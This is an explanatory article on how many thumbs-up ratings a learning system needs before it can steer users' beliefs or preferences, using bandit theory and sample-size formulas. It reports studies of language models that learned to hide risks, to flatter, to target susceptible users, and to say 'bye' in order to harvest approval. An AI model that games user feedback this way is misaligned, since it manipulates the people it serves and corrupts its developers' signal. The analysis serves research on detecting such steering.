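# How fast a system can learn to steer its users from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

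## What a rating is, and what it means to steer a user

Many online services learn from their users' approval. A video site promotes whatever gets more clicks, and a chatbot company trains the next version of its model on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users leave under replies. Both are optimizers, meaning learning systems that adjust their behaviour to get more approval. An optimizer can do this by giving people what they want, or by changing what they believe or want until they approve of what it gives them. How much yes-or-no feedback it needs before it finds the second way depends partly on statistics and partly on people.

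A woman with some savings asks a chatbot whether to invest in a friend's new restaurant. The chatbot could ask how long she could manage without the money and explain what tends to go wrong with new restaurants, which would leave her better able to decide. Or it could dwell on the friendship and the possible profits and leave out the chance of losing everything, so that she is keen to sign by the end. She presses thumbs up either way, and the company's log holds the same entry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of this situation in which unsure users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The language models they trained on the ratings came to leave out the drawbacks.

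### What a thumbs up records

A binary rating is a yes-or-no signal from a user about one response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions, defines the rating as a function that takes a context (the conversation so far) and a response, and returns 1 or 0. Many signs of satisfaction can serve as the rating, such as a thumbs-up, continuing the conversation, or returning the next day. Meta's team chose the heart emoji, which users attached to roughly 0.1% of the model's messages.

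Users rate so few responses that anyone using the ratings has to decide how to count the unrated ones. Han and colleagues labelled every response without a heart as 0, so a user who was pleased but did not react counts the same as one who was annoyed. The approval of a way of responding is the share of its ratings that are positive, and the approval gap between two ways of responding is the difference between their shares. If unrated responses count as negative, the average response has an approval of about one in a thousand, and the gaps between ways of responding are even smaller.

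A single thumbs up from the woman with the savings could reflect at least three things. She may simply be satisfied because she wanted a clear view of the risks and got one. Her beliefs may have changed, so that she now thinks new restaurants seldom fail. Or her preferences may have changed, so that she cares less than she did yesterday about keeping a reserve. More than one of these can happen at once, and the rating doesn't show which did.

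A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's output caused. Identifying one requires a baseline, because people also change their minds for other reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares how a person's evaluations would develop if the system did nothing with how they develop under the system's actual behaviour. If the two distributions of evaluations differ, the system has influenced the person. This definition is hard to apply in practice. For a news feed, "doing nothing" might mean a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no feed at all, and each baseline gives a different estimate of how much the feed changed its readers.

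### Persuasion, teaching and manipulation

This definition of influence covers many things that nobody objects to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't change them. A pupil can also consent to the change, or ask for it.

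The usual way to distinguish benign influence from manipulation is by how it works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe rational persuasion as being open about its goals, relying on relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to tell from legitimate influence in real cases.

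Carroll, Chan and colleagues review the four main criteria that researchers have proposed for manipulation. One is *incentive*, which exists when a behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. This is the easiest of the four to establish for an optimizer, because it depends on the training set-up, which the developer can inspect. But a system may never act on an incentive if it has seen too little data or its training was too weak, so the number of ratings helps determine when an incentive leads to actual behaviour.

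*Intent* is meant to rule out accidents, such as a system that finds a misleading reply while trying responses at random. Carroll, Chan and colleagues count a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. There is no agreed test for this. Most of the candidate tests require access to the system's model of the world, which cannot be read directly from a language model.

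*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably a precondition for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a serious difficulty for such views. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do most people who use peer pressure or guilt trips, yet these are standard examples of manipulation. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, whether or not it is covert, would include far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the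 user. Under that definition, whether the woman with the savings is being manipulated would depend largely on whether she knows that her ratings train the model.

The disagreement over *harm* has legal consequences. Changing the default on organ donor forms so that people must opt out raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many would call the result good. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it subverts a person's reasoning, but does harm as an outcome only if it changes beliefs or behaviour against the person's interest. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is based on outcomes, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, considers whether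 an influence is manipulation before considering whether it is wrong, which allows for manipulation that benefits the user.

"Steering" is a narrower term that is more useful for a question about speed. It means raising approval by changing a user's beliefs or preferences instead of suiting the ones the user already had. The maths tutor does not steer a pupil who came to learn maths, because the pupil wanted the change in belief. The second answer about the restaurant does steer. Steering requires a change in the user and a gain in approval, and an experimenter can measure both. It does not require intent, concealment or proof of harm, so it includes some cases that a philosopher would not call manipulation. A susceptible user is one who gives good ratings to responses that mislead or harm them, and the approval gained by steering comes largely from such users.

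### Learning from yes and no

The simplest mathematical picture of an optimizer is the bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. In the basic version, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm chooses from a fixed list of options, called arms, over a number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's payoff, so it has to spend some rounds on arms that may be worse to find out which is best.

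Suppose a chatbot has two styles of advice. Users approve of the frank style 60% of the time and the flattering style 65% of the time, an approval gap of five percentage points. The algorithm is not given either rate. Two quantities describe how well it does.

Regret is the total payoff lost compared with having used the best arm from the start:

regret after T rounds = T × (approval of the best arm) − (sum of the approval rates of the arms actually chosen)

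An algorithm that stuck with frank advice for 1,000 rated conversations would have a regret of 1,000 × 0.65 − 1,000 × 0.60 = 50 thumbs up. Regret here measures only lost approval, so an algorithm with low regret flatters almost everyone almost from the beginning.

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to identify the better arm with a stated probability. After 100 ratings of each style, the flattering style still has about a one in four chance of failing to come out ahead, because random variation can easily outweigh a gap of five points. After 1,000 ratings of each, that chance is about one in a hundred. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, study this two-arm case, including the version with binary feedback, as a model of the tests in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. They also point out that a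 strategy designed to keep regret low does badly at establishing which arm is worse, because it soon stops trying the arm that looks worse.

In many applications the algorithm also sees a context before it chooses, such as a visitor's location on a news site or the conversation so far with a chatbot. The aim is then to find the best policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, instead of one arm for everybody. For example, flattery might get worse ratings than another arm on average but better ratings from a minority of users whom the algorithm can recognise from the context.

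The basic bandit problem assumes that each arm's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, so playing a slot machine today does not change what it pays tomorrow. Kaufmann and colleagues explicitly set aside any long-term effect on users of seeing one option or the other. Steering breaks this assumption. If a month of flattering advice makes people more likely to approve of flattering advice, the algorithm is changing the approval rates it is trying to estimate.

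### From ratings to a trained model

A language model can write an enormous number of replies, and almost none of them will receive a rating. The standard way to handle this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a given output. Finally, they generate replies with the first model, score each reply with the reward model, and adjust the first model toward higher scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on text, and it mostly governs style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

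Preferences for RLHF usually come as comparisons: a person sees two replies and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, writes out in full. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

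The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A reward model applies a small number of judgements to every reply the system might write, so a preference for reassurance in a few thousand ratings can shape millions of conversations. The final training step then maximises reward rather than matching how often people prefer each reply. If people prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time, the reward difference is only about 0.4, but a model that maximises reward without any constraint will give the flattering reply every time.

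Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, so companies that train on these ratings have to adapt training methods that rely on comparing pairs of replies. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart, and used that probability as the reward. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns directly from replies labelled good or bad.

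### Annotators once, or users again and again

In the classic arrangement the judges are paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and a developer may train on their choices once and then release the model. Training on users tends to run as a loop. One turn of it, an update cycle, goes roughly like this:

1. The company deploys a version of the model.
2. Users talk to it, and a few of them rate what it writes.
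3. The company turns those ratings into a labelled dataset, and often into a new reward model.
4. It retrains the model to score higher, usually alongside other goals such as helpfulness and safety.
5. It tests the result, sometimes by giving different versions to different groups of users, and deploys the winner.

The ratings collected in the second step are on-policy data if the model being trained is the same version that wrote the rated replies. On-policy data gives the optimizer information about the model's latest habits, including any that the previous cycle introduced. OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests).

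There are good reasons to learn from users' ratings. Han and colleagues argue that annotators applying a rulebook are poor substitutes for people with their own goals, and users' ratings cost the company almost nothing. But users are also easier to exploit, as Williams and colleagues explain. A model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. With a user, it has the conversation, and sometimes a stored memory of earlier ones, so it can learn which tricks work on which users. Annotators lose this protection when they hold their own conversations with the model, because those conversations also reveal something about them.

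Users also often rate a response before its consequences arrive. The woman with the savings gives her rating on the evening she decides, two years before the restaurant closes. And because users return, what the model told them in February may affect how they rate it in March. An annotator's ratings don't depend on earlier conversations in this way unless she also uses the model at home. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that retraining on fresh feedback may not correct the problem, because a person the system has already influenced may sincerely ask for more of the same.

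### Three clocks

"How fast" can refer to the number of ratings, the number of update cycles, or calendar time, and a system can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Telling the two styles of advice apart took about 2,000 ratings. If users rate one reply in a thousand, collecting that many ratings takes two million replies. A service that writes a million replies a day gets there in two days, while one that writes ten thousand a day takes about seven months. Neither service's model changes until its company retrains it.

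More traffic does not always reduce the number of cycles. An optimizer learns only from ratings of replies the model has given. If the current model never talks anyone into a restaurant, the optimizer can't learn that doing so earns a thumbs-up, however many ratings it collects. The model may first have to drift toward slightly warmer and less careful answers, then change again after those are rated.

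## How many ratings it takes to find what raises approval

If the model already writes both helpful and steering replies now and then, the optimizer only has to detect which kind users approve of more. The number of ratings this takes depends mainly on the approval gap between the two, and it grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

### The basic count

If users approve of a style with probability p, one binary rating has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n ratings has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With n ratings for each of two styles, the gap between the two averages typically misses the true gap by about one standard error:

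standard error = √( [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n )

By convention, an experimenter accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. That means announcing one only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The experimenter also wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of finding a difference that does exist. For that, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives

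ratings per style = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

For approval rates of 80% and 82%, the variances sum to 0.16 + 0.1476 = 0.3076 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so the test needs about 6,000 ratings of each style. For 60% and 80%, it needs only about 80 of each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed.

Users rate few responses, so collecting enough ratings takes a far larger number of responses. At one rating per hundred responses, telling 80% approval from 82% would take 600,000 responses in each style. Several teams have published actual rates, and most are lower. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found ratings on 0.6% of turns in nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions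 with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%, and points out that pressing the button does almost nothing for the user's task. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, citing Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier technical disclosure. The Google figure is the most useful here because it covers both thumbs-up and thumbs-down and counts them per turn.

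| Approval rates | Ratings per style | Responses per style at a 1% rating rate | Responses per style at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,500 | 150,000 | 240,000 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 8,000 | 13,000 |

A careful experimenter needs this many ratings, but an optimizer can manage with fewer. If two styles are equally popular, choosing either one loses no approval, so an optimizer has no reason to guard against false alarms and can adopt whichever style is ahead. With true approval rates of 80% and 82%, the better style has an 80% chance of leading after about 550 ratings of each, and a 95% chance after about 2,100. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference by the usual standard, an auditor needs about eleven times as much data as an optimizer needs to have the same chance of exploiting it.

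The formula also works for approval rates as low as those for Meta's hearts. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's chatbot to attract hearts, then gave each version and a baseline a million prompts. The baseline got hearts on 0.1% of its replies. One version raised that rate by 9.7% in relative terms, to 0.1097%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The other raised it by 28%, which would happen by chance about four times in a billion. By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting the smaller lift requires about 1.7 million replies per version, compared with about 230,000 for the larger. A million prompts gave only a 56% chance of detecting the smaller lift.

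Han and colleagues' calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version. Ratings from the same user are correlated because some people leave hearts often and others never do. If each user contributes ten ratings and any two of those ratings have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, so the test needs 1.9 times as many ratings.

Companies can also infer approval from what users do next. Nam and colleagues ran an automatic sentiment analysis on developers' follow-up messages and found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A quarter of the labels they checked disagreed with human judgement. If a quarter of all labels were wrong at random, a two-point gap would shrink to one point, and the test would need about 35,000 labels per style instead of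 6,000. At 8% of turns, collecting them would take about 440,000 responses per style, less than half the number needed with thumbs ratings.

### How much one rating reveals

Information theory explains why so many ratings are needed. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A binary rating can carry at most one bit, and a rating with an 80% chance of being positive carries about 0.72 bits, almost none of which is about which style is better.

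The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how strongly an observation favours the truth over a rival hypothesis, on average. If a rating is positive with probability p in fact and with probability q under the rival hypothesis, then

KL(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If a style's true approval rate is 80% and the rival hypothesis is 82%, each thumbs down gives 0.152 bits of evidence for 80%, because a thumbs down is slightly more likely at that rate. Each thumbs up gives 0.036 bits against it. Four in five ratings are positive, so the two nearly cancel, leaving an average of about 0.002 bits per rating in favor of 80%. If the true rate is 60% and the rival hypothesis is 80%, the average is about 0.15 bits, roughly eighty times as much.

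Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, use this quantity to prove a minimum for any algorithm. Suppose flattery has 82% approval and frankness 80%, and compare this with a world in which frankness has the higher approval. An algorithm that is right 95% of the time in both worlds must choose flattery at least 95% of the time in the first and at most 5% of the time in the second. Only the ratings can tell it which world it is in, so they must differ enough between the two to account for the change. They must supply at least log₂(1/(2.4 × 0.05)), or about 3.1 bits.

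In the rival world that is hardest to rule out, both styles get about 81% approval, with frankness very slightly ahead. Each style's approval is then only one percentage point from its true value. Halving the distance cuts the information to about a quarter, so each rating provides about 0.00047 bits. Dividing 3.1 bits by this gives an average of at least about 6,500 ratings in total.

This is more than the roughly 4,200 ratings (2,100 for each style) that give the better style a 95% chance of leading. The lower figure assumes that someone knew in advance that the gap was two points and collected just enough ratings for it. Kaufmann and colleagues' minimum applies to algorithms that determine when to stop collecting ratings and must be right 95% of the time, whatever the gap is.

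With more than two options the minimum rises. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, consider one option that is slightly better than all the others, which are equal. For each of the others there is a rival world in which that option is really the best. Trying one option reveals nothing about another, so an algorithm has to try each of them often enough to rule out its rival world. To find an option within ε of the best among n, with error probability δ, the number of trials must be at least of the order of

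(n/ε²) × log(1/δ)

An earlier algorithm by other researchers achieves this number of ratings up to a constant factor. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number by a hundred, but greater certainty takes few additional ratings because the number depends on δ only through a logarithm.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis's constants are too loose to give realistic counts, but Kaufmann and colleagues give a tighter lower bound. If users approve of one style 82% of the time and nine others 80% of the time, an algorithm needs at least 16,000 ratings to pick the best style with a 5% chance of error. With 99 styles at 80%, it needs at least about 160,000. Each additional style adds about 1,600.

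This growth is smaller for a language model, because its reward model applies what it learns from one reply to similar ones. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,000 responses that users had explicitly rated, roughly half liked and half disliked. On a balanced test, it predicted users' reactions correctly 77% of the time, while the best of the 26 general-purpose language models they tried scored 75%. So a fairly small number of ratings can teach a model a good deal about what users like, but gathering them takes heavy traffic. At the dislike rate in Hong and colleagues' logs, collecting 8,559 dislikes takes more than five million sessions.

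A five-star scale would probably help the optimizer little if users' star ratings were as noisy as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) proves that learning to rank K candidate answers takes of the order of K log K times as many observations from yes-or-no comparisons as from graded scores, and puts the factor at about 24 for eight candidates. But the proof assumes that the scores reveal each answer's quality directly. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) assumes noisy scores and finds that yes-or-no comparisons are then about as efficient as graded scores.

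### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

In a standard A/B test, a company shows two versions equally often and stops after a preset number of users. An adaptive algorithm can stop early or show one version more often than the other. With only two versions, neither change helps as much as one might expect.

Stopping early saves many observations if the tester already knows the two approval rates and only has to learn which style has which. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in the textbook case with normally distributed payoffs, it cuts the average number of observations to a quarter. This advantage disappears when the rates are unknown. For very small error probabilities, an algorithm that chooses when to stop then needs as many observations as a test with a fixed number of observations if payoffs are normally distributed, and more if they are yes-or-no.

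Splitting trials unevenly between two options helps when one option's payoffs are much noisier, because the noisier option needs more trials. Two options with approval rates of 80% and 82% have almost equally noisy ratings. Under Kaufmann and colleagues' formula for normally distributed payoffs, the best uneven split would reduce the number of ratings needed by less than 0.1% compared with an even split.

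Adaptive allocation saves many more ratings when there are many options, because the algorithm can drop bad ones early. Suppose one of ten styles has 82% approval, another has 80% and the other eight have 60%. A fixed test that gives every style the 6,000 ratings needed to separate the top two uses 60,000 ratings. An adaptive test can drop each of the eight worst styles after about 60 ratings, so it needs fewer than 13,000 in total.

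Adaptive allocation also changes how many people the optimizer steers while it is learning. In a fixed test, half the users get the steering style until the test ends. An algorithm designed to keep regret low moves users to the leading style as evidence builds up. Kaufmann and colleagues restate a classic result by Lai and Robbins that limits how fast any such algorithm can make this shift. If the two styles have approval rates of 80% and 82%, an algorithm that reaches this limit uses the less popular style for about 10,500 of its first million rated replies. If the more popular style is the one that steers, nearly 99% of the million replies steer users.

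### Who bothers to rate

The counts so far assume the users who rate are typical of all users. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption on Yahoo!'s internet radio service. About 65% of the listeners they surveyed said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Some 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

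Marlin and colleagues had listeners rate ten songs drawn at random. Four and five stars were many times rarer than among the ratings the same people had given by choice. Some of that difference arose because listeners could influence what their station played and so heard more of what they liked, not because of who chose to rate. When someone had rated the same song on both occasions, the two ratings mostly agreed. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) analyzes Yahoo! data and shows that self-chosen ratings cluster at both ends of the scale, with one star the most common and five stars next.

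Dissatisfied chatbot users seem to speak up more than satisfied ones. Nam and colleagues found negative feeling in about 7% of developers' turns and positive feeling in about 1%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave.

A simple formula shows the effect on the ratings. Write approval as odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Then

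odds among the ratings = true odds × (share of pleased users who rate ÷ share of displeased users who rate)

If half of all users are pleased and pleased users are twice as likely to rate, about two-thirds of the ratings will be positive, no matter how many are collected. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive, though they estimated its true quality at 83% using their method. If the gap came only from a difference in willingness to rate, displeased users would have been about nine and a half times as likely to respond as pleased ones.

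An optimizer only has to rank the styles, though. If the ratio of pleased users' willingness to rate to displeased users' is the same for every style, the formula multiplies all the odds by the same number, and the best style still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when that ratio differs between styles.

Suppose frank advice pleases 82% of users and flattering advice pleases 80%. Suppose also that users pleased by flattery leave a rating 1.5% of the time, while all other users do so 1% of the time. The ratings will show 82% approval for frankness and nearly 86% for flattery. With 100 ratings of each, flattery has the higher approval rate about three times in four. With 1,000 of each, it does about 99 times in 100, and with more ratings it almost always does. More data therefore makes the optimizer more likely to choose flattery, even though it pleases fewer users. Treating unrated replies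 as negative, as Meta did, would increase flattery's advantage, because flattery would earn nearly one and a half times as many thumbs up per reply as frankness.

At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A model could therefore collect hearts by saying goodbye, whether or not the conversation had been useful. The model version they trained most heavily on hearts said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving.

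Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct for selective rating statistically. They took 20,000 model answers with known quality scores, kept the roughly 10,000 that fell into clear topics, and simulated displeased users who rated more often than pleased ones. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the estimate from raw ratings was 26%. A model that adjusted only for topic gave narrow 95% intervals, and none contained the true value in 50 simulated runs. The adjustment failed because each topic has three unknowns, which are the quality of the answers and the two groups' response rates. The count of ratings and the count of positive ones aren't enough to determine all three.

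Adding assumptions about the response rates fixed this, and all 50 intervals then contained the true value, although they were typically 40 points wide. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can derive these assumptions from any feedback channel. That seems too optimistic. The counts of thumbs up and down depend on both quality and users' willingness to respond, and the assumptions worked partly because they resembled the behaviour built into the simulation.

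A more reliable method is to ask a random sample of users to rate randomly chosen replies. Marlin and colleagues chose songs at random, but their listeners volunteered by clicking a link. Sampling users at random works only if most of those asked respond, because otherwise the raters are again self-selected.

### What ratings cannot tell apart

Even if every user rated every reply, we couldn't tell from the ratings whether a reply had satisfied people or steered them. In one possible world, reply A helps the woman with the savings think the decision through, and reply B talks her into the restaurant. In another, the two replies' effects are swapped. In both worlds, 82% of users approve of A and 80% approve of B.

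Every possible log of ratings is as likely in one world as in the other, so an algorithm that uses only the log and correctly names the steering reply 95% of the time in one world will be wrong 95% of the time in the other. The same conclusion follows from Kaufmann and colleagues' inequality, in which the available evidence is the number of ratings multiplied by the divergence per rating. The divergence here is zero, so the evidence is zero however many ratings are collected.

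None of this slows the optimizer. A beats B by two points in both worlds, so after a few thousand ratings the optimizer will probably have settled on A, whether A helps users or steers them. A better reward model would not change this, since one that predicted ratings perfectly would still score A higher in both worlds. Nam and colleagues describe a milder case, in which programmers may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. They call this a fundamental challenge for any evaluation that relies on feedback.

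The argument concerns only ratings, but a language model also has the text of its replies. Its earlier training included a great deal of text about flattery and sales talk, so it may well recognise such tactics in reply B. But a reward for approval gives it no incentive to act on that knowledge. Ratings from separate groups of users, or from the same users months later, might also differ between the worlds even when the overall averages match. More ratings would then help, if someone knew which pattern to look for.

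To tell frank advice from advice that steers users by misleading them, a developer has to measure something that differs between the two. Users' beliefs are fairly straightforward to measure. Before the conversation, the developer asks users how likely a new restaurant is to close within two years. It then randomly assigns them reply A or reply B and asks again afterwards. Both replies may change people's estimates, so the developer also has to compare the new estimates with actual closure rates. Frank advice should bring the estimates closer to those rates. Misleading advice should move them further away, or leave them wrong when the frank reply would have corrected them.

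Such a survey can be small, because a change in belief can be much larger than the change in approval it produces. If one reply leaves 40% of users believing that the restaurant is a safe investment and the other leaves 50%, the formula for two approval rates gives about 380 users per reply, far fewer than the 6,000 ratings needed to establish a two-point gap in approval. But the developer has to interrupt people with questions, and some will decline to answer.

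Preferences are harder to check, because there is no fact to compare them with. One could describe both replies and their usual effects to people who are about to ask for advice, and let them choose which to receive. Suppose 80% of users approve of a reply after getting it, but only 30% would have chosen it beforehand. Then at least half of all users approve of a reply they would have turned down. Some of them may be right to approve, since people are sometimes glad that their preferences changed in a way they wouldn't have asked for.

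## Choosing among many strategies and many kinds of user

Each additional style of advice takes about 1,600 ratings to test, so an optimizer that tested a thousand styles one by one would need about 1.6 million ratings. A language model can write in far more than a thousand styles. The task is manageable because replies resemble one another, as do users, and a rating of one reply is therefore also weak evidence about similar replies.

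### What stands in for the number of options

Suppose a reply has ten features that can each be on or off, such as warmth, brevity, praise for the user and a mention of the risks. These features combine into 2^10 = 1,024 styles. Testing each style separately with 6,000 ratings, enough to detect a two-point gap, would take about six million ratings.

The optimizer needs far fewer ratings if each feature raises or lowers approval by a fixed amount, regardless of the other nine. It can then switch features on and off at random and compare all the replies that contain praise with all those that don't. This comparison takes about 6,000 ratings on each side, and the same 12,000 ratings can be used to test the other nine features.

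In a contextual bandit, a feature can combine the reply with the user, such as praise for a user who sounds unsure. If approval is a weighted sum of d such features, the optimizer has only d weights to learn, however many users and replies there are. But one feature's effect can depend on another. Praise may please people when it comes with cautious advice and annoy them when it comes with a sales pitch. Giving every pair of the ten features its own effect adds 45 weights, and giving every combination its own effect means learning all 1,024 styles separately.

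A reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum, so theorists also study general function classes, which are sets of candidate rules that each assign a score to every reply in every context. The number of ratings needed then depends partly on the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles this part of the requirement.

The other is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest list of replies in which, for each reply, two candidate rules nearly agree about all the earlier replies but disagree about this one. For unrelated styles it is roughly the number of styles, and for a weighted sum it is roughly d. It can be large even when there are few candidate rules. If each rule makes a single reply excellent and all the others ordinary, then each failed reply eliminates only one rule, and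 the optimizer has to try the rules one at a time.

Flattery is probably easy to find in this sense, because flattering replies have a lot in common. A single odd phrase that happens to win people over would be much harder to find. The eluder dimension of a flexible neural network can be enormous, so these theorems explain how learning can be fast, but they don't predict how many ratings a particular company will need.

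### Comparisons and near-unanimous approval

Much of this theory concerns dueling bandits, in which the optimizer shows two replies and learns only which one the user prefers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the user prefers one reply follows a logistic curve, which is steepest where the two replies are evenly matched and almost flat where one is nearly always preferred.

Comparisons on the flat part of the curve give little information about the size of a score difference. By the usual formula, it takes about 66 comparisons of each kind to distinguish a score difference of 0 from a difference of 1. It takes about 4,000 of each kind to distinguish a difference of 5 from a difference of 6, because the win rates are so close, at 99.3% and 99.8%.

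The constant κ (kappa) measures how bad this can get, and equals one divided by the slope of the curve at the most lopsided comparison possible. If scores run from −S to S, κ is roughly e^(2S), which is above 22,000 for S = 5. Earlier regret bounds for weighted sums were proportional to κd√T after T comparisons. The bound on average regret per comparison is then proportional to κd/√T, so the number of comparisons needed to bring it down to a given level grows with κ², which is nearly 500 million at S = 5. These bounds suggest that learning would be extremely slow when preferences are nearly unanimous.

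These were upper bounds, however, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a much better one. Their algorithm picks the pair of replies with the highest estimated scores, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, its regret is at most

√(eluder dimension × log of class size × T / slope at the best pair) + κ × (a term that grows only logarithmically with T)

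As the algorithm learns, both replies in a pair get close to the best one. They are then evenly matched, so the slope is 1/4 and each comparison is about as informative as possible. The lopsided comparisons come early, so κ affects only the second term, and in the long run comparisons are as statistically efficient as noisy scores.

Reaching the long run can take a great many comparisons, though. For a weighted sum of d features, the bound becomes about 2d√T + κd³. With ten features and S = 5, the second term is about 22 million, and the first overtakes it only after more than a trillion comparisons. With S = 1, that happens after about 230,000. The hidden constants could change these figures a lot, but the result is clearly most useful when preferences are not too lopsided to begin with.

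A thumbs up rates a single reply without comparing it to another, so the ratings don't drift toward an even split. If 98% of users approve of the best reply, the slope at that reply is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, but there is also less approval to lose. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite an earlier result for this case. It gives the leading term of the regret, measured in lost approval, as d√(slope × T). This term is between three and four times smaller at 98% approval than at 50%.

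### A susceptible minority

Context matters most when steering works on only a few people. Suppose a steering style raises approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, the share that Williams and colleagues made exploitable in one of their simulated populations. Everyone else likes the frank and steering styles equally, and overall approval of the frank style is 80%. Steering then raises overall approval by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, to 80.8%. The usual formula gives

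7.84 × (0.160 + 0.155) / 0.008² ≈ 39,000 ratings per style

Within the susceptible group the gap is 40 points, and the same formula gives

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.4² ≈ 17 ratings per style

If one rating in fifty comes from this group, collecting 17 of its ratings takes about 850 ratings overall. At Google's rate of 0.6 ratings per hundred responses, that is about 140,000 responses per style instead of 6.5 million.

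The optimizer doesn't have to identify the susceptible users exactly. It might only be able to pick out a larger set of users that contains all of them.

| Users the optimizer picks out | Share of them who are susceptible | Ratings per style, counting all users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 39,000 |
| 20% of users | 10% | 8,000 |
| 4% of users | 50% | 1,700 |
| 2% of users | 100% | 850 |

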